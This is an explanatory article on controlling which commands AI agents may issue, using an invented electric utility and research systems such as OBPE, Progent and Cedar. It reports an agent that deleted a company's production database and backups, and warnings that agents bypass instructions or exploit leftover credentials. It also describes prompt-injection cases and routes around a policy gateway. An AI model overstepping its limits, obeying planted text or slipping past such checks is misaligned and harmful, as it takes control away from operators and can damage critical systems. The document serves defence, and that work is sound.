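# Controlling which commands an AI agent may issue, and to whom, in government testbeds and critical systems

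## Commands, principals and permissions: the basic terms

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes text for a person to read, an agent can also search a database, send an email, run a program or operate a machine, often through many steps and with little supervision. Deciding which actions it may take is a problem of access control, a field of computer security that took shape when several people began to share one computer. Lampson (1971) wrote in *Protection* that designers first built protection into computers to keep one user's malice or error from harming the others, and that the same reasons apply equally to programs. They apply fairly strongly to an agent, because it is a program whose makers have not written out in advance what it will do.

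Governments have taken up the problem because agents already work in places where a wrong command does real damage. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced that six agencies from five countries had released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on May 1, 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but advise organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they say, organizations should assume that agents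 may behave unexpectedly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition of the same guidance last modified in September, keeps the advice on access and low-risk tasks.

### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces only text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the cycle that follows:

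1. The application sends the model a prompt together with the list of tools.
2. The model responds with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments for it.
3. The application reads the call and runs the corresponding code.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its final answer or makes further calls, in which case the cycle continues.

In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model returns a call to a tool named get_weather with "Paris" as the location. The application looks up the temperature and returns 25 degrees, and the model writes the reply that the user sees. Only the application connects to the weather service and holds any password the service requires, and it can decline to run the call. Control over commands therefore has to happen after the model proposes a call and before the application runs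 it. This is where a system needs a decision point, which evaluates the rules, and an enforcement point, which every command must pass through.

OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which makes the model's calls adhere to the schema. Strict mode constrains only the form of a call, so a request to open a circuit breaker can fit the schema even if nobody wanted the breaker opened.

A command is an agent's request for something to happen outside it, together with the arguments that specify the details. It usually takes the form of a tool call. Sending a message to a person and instructing another agent both count as commands. The model's intermediate reasoning does not count, because it changes nothing outside the agent until some software acts on it.

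Consider an invented electric utility with an agent in its control room. The agent helps to plan maintenance on the grid, and it has four commands:

- read_telemetry(substation) returns current measurements from a substation, such as voltages and the positions of its breakers.
- draft_switching_order(text) saves a draft of a switching order, the written sequence of steps by which staff take a line out of service and bring it back.
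- operate_breaker(id, open or close) opens or closes a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt the current in a line.
- send_message(recipient, text) sends text to a person or to another agent.

The agent's commands can reach a control-room operator, a maintenance contractor, a second agent and the breakers. If the operator reads a bad draft, she loses a few minutes. A bad breaker operation can black out a district or put voltage on a line that a crew is repairing. Drafting fits the joint guidance's idea of a low-risk task reasonably well, but operating breakers plainly does not. Messages are harder to classify because their risk depends on who receives them and what they contain.

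### Requests and policies

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and thus as the unit of accountability. For AI agents, the term needs a slightly wider definition: any person, program, agent or device that can hold authority or be identified in a rule. A circuit breaker, for example, has no authority but counts as a principal because rules about breakers must identify it.

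A principal can have any of three roles in a command. The issuer is the agent that sends it, the sponsor is the party on whose behalf the agent sends it, and the recipient is the party or device that receives it. The same principal can have different roles in different commands. A control-room operator is the sponsor when she asks the agent for a draft, and the recipient when the agent messages her. A second agent can receive a message and then issue its own commands.

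Keeping issuer and sponsor apart matters because the easy way to set up an agent is to let it act with all the rights of the employee who uses it. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at a conference in October 2026 that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles (MeriTalk, *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, 2026).

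With these roles in place, a request has six parts:

(issuer, sponsor, command, arguments, recipient, circumstances)

The circumstances are whatever else a rule may need to consult, such as the time of day, the state of the line, the agent's earlier commands or the origin of the text in an argument. A policy is a set of machine-checked rules that maps every such request to one of three answers:

policy(request) = permit, deny or ask

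"Ask" means the software holds the command until a person decides. Suppose the operator tells the agent to open breaker 12 while the line is in service. The request is (agent, operator, operate_breaker, (12, open), breaker 12, line in service), and a cautious utility's policy would return "ask". If the contractor gives the same instruction, only the sponsor changes, and the policy can return "deny". A rule based only on the command's name would return the same answer for both requests.

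### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that principal may make it. For example, a contractor may prove his identity but still lack permission to open a breaker.

Lampson used an example to show why the proof of identity must not come from the sender. A process named 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9 to another process, which receives 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the sender's name at the front, and the sender cannot change it. Knowing the number 6389 does not help anyone impersonate that process, because the number is a name and not a password.

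The same reasoning applies to an agent's tool calls. If a call has a field for the sponsor and the model fills in "control-room operator", that does not prove the operator sponsored the call. The surrounding software has to supply the value, for instance from the operator's login session. OpenAI gives developers similar advice about ordinary arguments, though its aim is to reduce the model's work. If the application already has the order number for a refund, the code should pass it rather than have the model fill it in.

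The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. They warn that attackers can steal keys that an organization never changes, protects poorly or shares among several agents. Anyone who holds a stolen key can authenticate as the agent, and even sound authorization rules will then grant them all of the agent's permissions.

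What should count as one agent is not fully settled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the data that identify an agent should stay fixed or last only for a task. If the utility replaces the model inside its agent but keeps the agent's name and keys, the policy will apply to the new system exactly as it did to the old one, even if the new system behaves differently.

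### The access matrix

Lampson's paper also contains the standard picture of who may do what. It is a matrix with a row for each domain, meaning a context that carries certain powers, and a column for each object that needs protection. The cell where a row and a column meet lists the kinds of access that the domain has to the object. With principals as the rows, part of the utility's matrix might look like this:

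| | Telemetry | Order drafts | Breaker 12 | Operator | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | read | write | – | message | – |
| **Second agent** | read | – | – | message | – |
| **Operator** | read | read, write | open, close | – | message |
| **Contractor** | – | read | – | message | – |

The operator and the contractor appear as both rows and columns, which the scheme allows because Lampson treats domains as objects too. Real matrices are mostly empty, so systems rarely store them whole. A system can store each row with its principal as a list of capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right of access. Or it can store each column with its object as an access control list, which names everyone who may use the object.

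Some cells in Lampson's matrix hold rights to change the matrix itself, which makes it harder to determine what access a user could gain. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user named O'Hara. To determine whether he could gain access to a certain file, one must check his current access, whether he may change the file's list of users, whether he may change who is allowed to change that list, and so on. An agent that can edit its own policy has, in effect, every permission that the policy language can express. The joint guidance therefore recommends that organizations prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

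The matrix is too coarse for the utility because each cell records only a relation between a principal and an object, with no place for the sponsor, the arguments or the circumstances, and no way to write "ask". The utility must therefore either give the agent standing power to open breaker 12 or leave the cell empty, as it is here. Lampson had already suggested letting an object's owner replace a fixed entry with a procedure that determines who gets access. A policy over six-part requests develops that idea.

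### Least privilege and default deny

The utility still has to decide which permissions to grant, because the matrix and the request form don't determine that. Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles for this decision, and two of them matter most for agents.

Least privilege requires every program and user to have only the privileges needed for the job. It mainly serves to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. Applied to agents, the principle means that a principal holds only the permissions its task needs, and only while it needs them. If an agent must open breaker 12 during one planned outage on Tuesday night, it should have permission to open only that breaker, and only during the outage.

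In an example from the joint guidance, an organization ignores this and gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider tells the agent to apply a patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, although installing patches doesn't require the power to delete those logs. The insider also had no authority to delete them, which makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its authority for a person who lacks it.

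Default deny means that the software refuses a command unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose the utility lists the breakers that the agent must not operate and forgets to add a new one. The agent could then operate that breaker, and nobody would notice the mistake in normal use. If the utility had instead listed the breakers that the agent may operate, the same mistake would have blocked a legitimate command, and the operator would have reported the problem that day.

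The drawback of default deny is that work stops when no rule permits it, and an agent's work is hard to foresee. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design breaks one, that part of the design needs careful review.

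### Permissions, instructions and prompt injection

Instead of a policy, the utility could write "never operate a breaker without the operator's approval" in the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). OpenAI's guide similarly advises developers to describe in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to. Such an instruction influences what the model proposes, but the model may fail to follow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives". A permission governs what the software executes, whatever the model proposes. Instructions are therefore a poor place for a limit that must hold, but they remain useful, since no policy can express "write the order so that a tired operator can follow it", and an agent told its limits spends less time on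 commands that the software will refuse.

A case from May 2026 shows what can happen without such a limit. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS, a company that provides software to automotive businesses, found mismatched credentials during routine work and responded by deleting the company's entire production database and its backups. The company's chief executive claimed that the agent got past its guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation. If his account is right, a single rule that returned "ask" for deletions would have held the command until a person had seen it.

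Attackers can exploit the weakness of instructions through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because web pages, emails and tool results enter the same context as the user's request, and the model can't reliably tell which sentences carry authority. The joint guidance gives the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the utility, the agent might read the contractor's work report to draft a switching order, and the report might say that breaker 12 must open at once for the safety of the crew. That line could have come from the contractor or from someone who broke into his mailbox. If the model complies, it proposes operate_breaker(12, open), and the call looks identical to one the operator requested.

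An agent can also issue a harmful command that nobody planted. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed. "Super intelligence" (SI) here simply means AI, and an executive order told US agencies to adopt the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. "Uninstructed" excludes anything the operator or an attacker directed, so actions that result from prompt injection do not qualify. The agencies' examples, as listed in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, include unauthorized manipulation of physical actuators and unauthorized communications with external parties. At the utility, these would be misuses of operate_breaker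 and send_message. Investigators need to determine afterwards whether an attacker planted the command, but a rule that forbids the agent to open breaker 12 while the line is in service returns "deny" in either case.

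## Placing the check outside the model

The utility's rule about breaker 12 protects nobody unless some software applies it to every call the model proposes. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described such software as a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and whatever they want to use. It has to meet three conditions:

- Programs cannot reach a protected object without going through it.
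- Programs cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

A rule in a system prompt only influences the model, so it fails the first two conditions. It fails the third because nobody can verify a large language model the way a careful reviewer can verify a short program.

### One command from proposal to log

Suppose the model proposes operate_breaker(12, open) during the operator's session, while the line is in service. The utility has placed a gateway, a program that receives every tool call, between the agent and the system that controls the breakers. The gateway is the enforcement point, and it handles the call in five steps:

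1. It receives the call and holds it.
2. It adds the parts of the request that the model must not supply. The issuer comes from the agent's cryptographic key, the sponsor from the operator's login session, and the state of the line from the breaker control system.
3. It sends the full request to the decision point, which evaluates the policy and returns "ask".
4. It waits for an authorized person. If she approves, the gateway forwards the command with a credential that the agent never holds. If she refuses or a time limit passes, the gateway drops the command.
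5. It records the request, the answer, the rule behind the answer and the outcome in a log.

The gateway and the decision point together form the utility's reference monitor. The agent should not be able to write to the log, because it could then erase the traces of its own mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in enclaves that have no write access to logs.

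The gateway must also repeat the check for every command. The joint guidance describes a customer-support agent that received broad access at start-up and then relied on stored authorization decisions. When an attacker compromised a connected scheduling component, the agent could still call sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. At the utility, a "permit" issued for breaker 12 at ten o'clock, when the line is dead, must no longer apply when the line returns to service at half past ten.

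Under default deny, the gateway refuses every command if the decision point fails. The agent then can't operate the breakers until the decision point works again, so the utility needs staff who can still operate them through their own controls.

### Five places for a check

A gateway is only one option. The places differ mainly in what information is available there.

| Place | Information available | What the check misses |
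|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | The conversation, the plan and every proposed call | Changes to the check itself, if the agent can edit its own files |
| A gateway in front of the tools | Command, arguments, issuer, sponsor and earlier calls | Calls that take another route |
| The receiving service | The credential, and the exact state of its own records or equipment | The agent's task, and often the sponsor |
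| The operating system's sandbox | The files, programs and connections that the agent uses | What a file or connection means for the task |
| The network exit | Destinations and amounts of traffic | Encrypted contents, and everything that stays inside the network |

A check in the agent's own code has the most context but is the least protected. Leaving operate_breaker off the model's tool list is an even weaker safeguard, because a call to it will still work if the underlying software accepts it.

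The receiving service has the opposite problem, because its access rules cover what a credential may do but not what an agent was assigned to do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarize the issues of one engineering project but holds a credential that can read many projects. The service treats reads of the right project and the wrong one as equally valid.

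A sandbox confines the agent's process and can catch actions that never take the form of a tool call, such as those of a script the agent wrote and ran. But the operating system handles files and connections, so someone has to work out from these what the agent is doing. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents at this level, combines a sandbox with a procedure that infers what an agent's actions mean from its processes, files and network calls. It also includes machine-checked verification, which is relevant to Anderson's third condition.

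A list of permitted destinations at the network exit can stop the agent from contacting an unknown server, but it can't distinguish a harmless email from a harmful one when both go through the same permitted mail server. The gateway is usually the best place to enforce rules that depend on the sponsor, the arguments and the circumstances, with the sandbox and the network exit as backup. The joint guidance likewise advises organizations to use overlapping layers of defense.

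### Why the model should not apply its own rules

The argument for an outside check has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Material that a model reads can mislead it.
2. A misled model cannot be trusted to apply a rule.
3. Therefore something that the model cannot alter must apply the rule.

Prompt injection is enough to establish premise 1. Premise 2 is easier to dispute, because a model might believe a planted sentence about the contractor's schedule and still refuse to open the breaker. Millstone and colleagues reply that relying on a prompt makes the same model interpret untrusted data and enforce its own limits, so a successful injection can also change how it enforces them. They acknowledge that the theoretical results they cite on the limits of checking models do not show that any particular attack is undetectable. Premise 2 is therefore best read as a claim about reliability. A good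 model may apply the rule nearly every time, which is good enough for drafting switching orders but not for operating breakers.

The component that applies the rule must be beyond the agent's reach, and planted text must not be able to influence its decision. The agent's model cannot alter a second language model on another machine, but the same planted text can mislead that second model too if it reads it. A fixed rule that compares the state of the line with "in service" avoids this problem, provided that the state comes from the control system. If the state came from the agent's own summary of the contractor's report, an attacker could get past the rule by misleading the agent's model.

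### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

Millstone and colleagues built and tested such a gateway, called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). It checks each call before the call can take effect, and it filters the response before any of it enters the model's context, because a model can leak or act on whatever it has read. A connector component translates each exchange into terms that rules can refer to, such as the action, the resource, the records and their fields.

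Two parties write the policy. The data owner, who is responsible for the source, sets the maximum that any agent may do. Whoever builds or runs a particular agent can add an agent policy, which can only narrow the owner's grant. If the three answers run from strict to lenient as deny < ask < permit, the result for a call is

answer = the stricter of (owner's answer, agent policy's answer)

and, for everything that the two policies let through,

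allowed(owner and agent policy) ⊆ allowed(owner policy).

The credential that the gateway holds sets an outer limit, since no policy can make the service accept more than the credential allows.

The same logic applies to data. Suppose the utility's data owner lets agents read voltage, breaker position and crew location in up to 500 telemetry records from any district. The maintenance agent's policy limits it to 100 records from the northern district and lists voltage, breaker position and customer names. The agent can then read only voltage and breaker position, in at most 100 northern records. It can't read crew location, which its own policy omits, or customer names, which the owner didn't grant. Even a careless or ambitious agent builder can only narrow the access the owner allowed.

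Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules does not affect the result and that an agent policy cannot widen the owner's ceiling. The proofs rest on assumptions that the utility would have to make true itself:

- The platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments that the model writes.
- Every relevant call and every complete response passes through the gateway.
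- The connector describes calls correctly and exposes every field that a rule needs.
- The gateway refuses any call that no owner rule permits.
- The information about circumstances is trustworthy and stays fixed while the gateway evaluates a call.

None of this helps if the owner sets the wrong ceiling. The connector assumption may also be hard to meet with existing tools. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. Without that declaration, a gateway cannot reliably find the field it should remove.

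### What the evaluation found

The researchers ran 71 tasks against simulated versions of Jira, a program for tracking issues, and ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. One group received only a description of their role and tools, a second also received six rules on handling data, and a third had both the rules and the gateway. The study included 3,621 trials, counting some further comparisons.

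Its main security measure was the "trace failure", which occurred when protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. A "safe and useful" result required the agent to finish the allowed work without a trace failure and without revealing a protected fact in paraphrase. A language model judged the parts that could not be determined from the software logs.

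| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the model's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

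The middle column shows how well the model enforces its own rules when it is directly tested. With the prompt, the agents disclosed much less in their final answers, but they still read protected data about as often as before and made most of the forbidden changes. This supports premise 2 fairly well, although a model could be given a stronger defence than six rules in a prompt.

The raw percentages somewhat exaggerate the gateway's effect because some scenarios supplied more trials than others. When each scenario counts equally, the gateway reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). It also reduced trace failures in 20 of the tasks when another model played an attacker who could rephrase its request after each reply. The attacker caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the gateway and in 2 of 227 with it.

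The fall in fulfilled tasks, from 79.1% to 60.9%, is harder to interpret. In twelve of the 71 tasks the correct response was to refuse or hold the requested operation, and the judge counted those as unfulfilled. Only five tasks should have passed through untouched, so the study can't show how often such a gateway would obstruct ordinary work, which is what a utility would most want to know before buying one. It also matters that the researchers work at Redpanda Data, whose production system is the basis for the prototype, and that they tested it on simulated services.

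Some leaks got past the gateway without any fault in its rules, because agents could infer information that had been removed from responses. Four answers contained an exact protected email address that the model had never received. The agent had worked it out from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent filtered records by a hidden email field and learned about the addresses from the number of records returned.

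### What a second model can add

The utility's policy can permit send_message to the contractor and limit the length of the text, but no set of fixed rules will reliably catch a message that tells a crew to start work before the line is dead. A language model can often recognize the danger, which is the best reason for model-based guards, in which a second model examines what the first one proposes. GuardAgent and ShieldAgent are research systems of this kind, and the joint guidance advises organizations to deploy a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before the main agent carries them out.

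Millstone and colleagues compared their gateway with one such guard, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model that reviewed each message the agent wrote and could replace it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, trace failures occurred in 58.6% of trials with the reviewer and in none with the gateway, and the reviewer required 930 additional model calls. But the reviewer read only the agent's messages, after the tools had already run, so it could not keep data from the model or stop a change. The result is therefore stronger evidence against late review than against model-based review in general. A guard that examined calls before execution might do considerably better.

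The safest way to combine the rules and the guard is to let the guard make an answer stricter but never looser. If the rules permit a command and the guard flags a possible attack, the answer becomes "ask". If the rules deny the command, it stays denied regardless of the guard's output. An attacker who fools the guard then gains only what the rules already allowed, though the guard will raise some false alarms. Letting the guard grant permissions would bring back the problem in premise 2, because an attacker could mislead the guard's model instead.

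### A gateway in commercial use

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway of this type. Its documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes a policy engine that a developer attaches to a gateway. The gateway intercepts each request from the agent, and the engine evaluates it against the developer's rules before the agent can use a tool. Rules can refer to the user's identity and the arguments of the call. Developers write them in Cedar, an open-source policy language that OBPE also uses, or describe them in English and let the service draft the Cedar version. Automated checks look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The service logs every decision.

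AWS also lets a rule use a model-based guard. The guard returns a score, such as how likely a text is to be a prompt attack, and the rule determines what happens next. The rule always treats a given score the same way, but the guard's score can be wrong.

Millstone and colleagues read the documentation to mean that AgentCore's rules do not selectively filter the records a tool returns. If they are right, a permitted read delivers the whole response, including any secrets or planted instructions, unless the tool or another layer removes them.

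### NIST's ten tenets

NIST has adopted the separation of policy from reasoning as a design principle. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets on October 27. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets between them require the following:

- Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
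- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- Decisions about access are deterministic.
- A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter keeps track of its actions.

Separating policy from the agent's reasoning keeps the permissions out of its prompt, memory and plan, where a planted instruction could change them.

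A deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same request under the same circumstances. The utility can therefore test its policy before deploying the agent, and an investigator can later reproduce the decision that let a command through. A language model acting as the judge might refuse a call one day and allow it the next because of a small change in wording. If a rule is mistaken, however, a deterministic check will repeat the error every time the rule applies.

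The tenets depend on one another. Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic decisions together. At the utility, for instance, a deterministic rule that ignored the sponsor would still let the contractor use the agent's authority. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and its demonstration project is meant to close that gap.

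### Routes around the gateway

The main weakness of any enforcement point is that it governs only the commands that pass through it. Suppose a technician left a password for the breaker control system in a file on the machine where the agent runs programs. If the agent uses that password to connect directly, the decision point never evaluates the request and the gateway logs nothing. The agent could also bypass the check through an open network path to a system that requires no password.

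Utilities should expect agents to come across such gaps. @IT's Japanese report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes NIST's August 2026 warning that an agent may find credentials left in its environment and use them to extend its access. In their October practices, as summarized by National Law Review, NIST, the NSA and CISA go further and tell organizations to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They also recommend strict lists of permitted network destinations, with the traffic routed through a monitored gateway.

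For the utility, the breaker credential should exist only behind the gateway, and the breaker control system should refuse connections from anywhere else. The agent's machine should hold no other passwords, and its sandbox should block connections that the task does not need. These are ordinary security measures, but the gateway's guarantees depend on them.

An agent can also bypass the check through another agent. OBPE does not secure the messages that agents send one another, and it governs a later call only if the platform identifies the agent that makes it. If the utility gave its second agent permission to open breaker 12, the maintenance agent could ask it to do so in an ordinary message. The gateway would then check the second agent's permissions and allow the operation, unless the request also identified the maintenance agent as the original requester.

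## Rules on a command and its arguments

The simplest rules list the tools that the agent may call, and the gateway refuses everything else. That is good enough for read_telemetry, which does little harm whichever substation the agent reads. But such a list can't distinguish one send_message call from another, so the gateway must either allow both a routine note to the operator and a false all-clear to the contractor, or block both.

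*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares a list of allowed tools with rules that also check the tools' arguments. For the list, a language model chose the tools a task required before the agent started, and the software removed the others. The agent completed fewer tasks with the list than with the finer rules, and more attacks succeeded. According to the paper, both results occurred because removing a tool blocks its legitimate uses, while keeping it lets attackers misuse it.

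### The form of a rule

An argument-level rule consists of an effect, a tool and a conjunction of conditions on the arguments:

rule = (effect, tool, condition 1 and condition 2 and … and condition n)

The rule applies to a call if the call names that tool and its arguments meet every condition. The utility might write:

permit send_message when recipient = operator and text has at most 500 characters

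Under default deny, if this is the only rule about send_message, the agent can send only short messages, and only to the operator. The form needs no "or" between conditions, because adding a second permit rule for the same tool has the same effect. Adding a condition makes a rule apply to fewer calls, so it makes a permit rule stricter but a forbid rule more lenient. This is easy to get wrong when editing a long policy.

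### How Progent evaluates a call

Progent is a research system that places a policy check between an agent and its tools. Each of its rules allows or forbids calls to one tool. The conditions can compare an argument with a fixed value, look for it in a list, measure the length of an array or match text against a pattern. Each condition concerns a single argument, so a rule can't require that a job's end time come after its start time. When the agent proposes a call, Progent proceeds as follows:

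1. It collects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules ahead of the allow rules.
2. It inserts the call's actual arguments into each rule's conditions and stops at the first rule that applies.
3. If that is an allow rule, the call runs unchanged. If it is a forbid rule, the rule's fallback runs instead.
4. If no rule applies, a default fallback runs.

In short,

allowed(call) = no forbid rule applies, and at least one allow rule applies

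The fallback can end the agent's run, ask the user to decide or return an error message to the model. The experiments used the error message, which gives the reason for the block and invites the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This helps when the agent has mistyped a substation's name. After a refused breaker operation, however, the utility is unlikely to want its agent to look for another way to carry it out, so ending the run or asking the operator would be safer.

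### How the policy changes during a task

A policy broad enough for every task would permit most attacks, and nobody can write a new one by hand for each request. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

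1. The first policy allows only a search for that email, with its sender and subject fixed.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the account and sending a Slack message. These are new permissions, so they need approval.
3. The lookup returns the account name "alice". The model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient, and the change takes effect automatically.
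4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this misleads the model into proposing a rule for send_email, the proposal again needs approval.
5. Without that approval, Progent blocks the agent's attempt to forward the inbox. The agent receives an error message and goes on to post the summary.

To determine whether a revision needs approval, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values could make a logical formula true. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If no such call exists, then

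allowed(new policy) ⊆ allowed(old policy)

and the change is a narrowing. Anything else counts as an expansion, even if the policy becomes no larger. If the utility's policy replaced the operator with the contractor as the only permitted recipient, for example, the solver would flag the change. The agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval, however badly an attacker misleads the model that writes the policy.

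The approval is weaker, because the legitimate expansion in step 2 and the malicious one in step 4 both come from text in an email and the solver treats them the same way, so whoever approves them has to tell them apart.

Progent also lets an organization write a generic policy that stays the same across tasks. If the generic policy explicitly allows or forbids a call, that result is final. Otherwise, the task's own policy applies. The task's policy can therefore allow a call that the generic policy has no rule about, so the procedure does not support the paper's claim that the combination never allows more than the generic policy alone. The task's policy cannot override an explicit forbid rule, so a utility that wanted the generic policy to set a firm limit would have to explicitly forbid every call outside that limit.

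### What Progent's experiments found

Shi and colleagues used two benchmarks that hide an attacker's instructions in the data an agent's tools return. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. In the main runs, OpenAI's gpt-4o acted as the agent and wrote and revised the policies. It wrote all the rules for ASB, but for AgentDojo the researchers added a generic policy by hand that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task.

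| Benchmark and policy | Attack success |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no policy | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy without revisions | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, every revision approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and each expansion | 0% |
| ASB, no policy | 70.3% |
| ASB, every revision approved automatically | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules with additional human insight | 0% |

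The main runs approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the solver's guarantee had no effect. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore reflects how well gpt-4o wrote and revised policies, and the strict enforcement of those policies. Rejecting every expansion reduced attack success further. Planted text instructing the policy-writing model to allow all tools raised attack success only slightly.

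The paper charts task success and describes it as maintained on both benchmarks. With other models as the agent, task success stayed the same or fell slightly without an attack, and rose under attack. Freezing the first policy lowered task success compared with allowing revisions, as expected when a task depends on information the agent has not yet read. Approving expansions need not be a great burden, since they made up only 6% of the revisions on AgentDojo.

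The size of the improvement depends on the agent. The gpt-4o version tested dates from August 2024. With an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a policy and 0.5% with one. The researchers also excluded two attacks that steer a travel agent towards one legitimate hotel instead of another. Progent can't stop these attacks because the permissions required for the task allow the agent to book either hotel. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones.

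### Permit and forbid in Cedar

Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of a call, but the utility also needs rules about the issuer and the circumstances. Cedar, the language behind AWS's gateway and Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, can express them. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a general language for deciding who may do what in an application. A Cedar statement begins with "permit" or "forbid", followed by a scope that limits the principal, action and resource it applies to. Optional "when" and "unless" clauses add conditions, which can refer to the context, a record of facts about the request such as the time.

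Cedar's documentation sets out how the engine combines the statements:

1. If any forbid statement applies, the answer is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit statement applies, the answer is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the answer is Deny.

These rules lead to the same result as Progent's. They also make a policy easier to review, because a forbid statement holds regardless of which permits someone adds later. The order of the statements does not matter, and Cedar has no general loops, so every evaluation ends with a definite answer. Cedar has no "ask", but the utility's gateway could provide it by getting the operator's approval, recording that in the context and evaluating the request again.

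### Three rules and four requests

Suppose the utility plans an outage for Tuesday night and wants the agent to operate breaker 12. The gateway reads from the utility's crew register whether anyone is still working on the line, and the utility writes three rules in Cedar:

```
// Rule 1: the agent may operate breaker 12.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"maintenance",
  action == Action::"operate_breaker",
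  resource == Breaker::"12"
);

// Rule 2: nobody may close a breaker while a crew is on the line.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"operate_breaker",
  resource
)
when { context.position == "close" && context.crew_on_line };

// Rule 3: the agent may message the operator.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"maintenance",
  action == Action::"send_message",
  resource == Person::"operator"
);
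```

The agent then proposes four commands:

| Request | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open breaker 12, no crew on the line | applies | does not apply | does not apply | Allow |
| Close breaker 12, crew on the line | applies | applies | does not apply | Deny |
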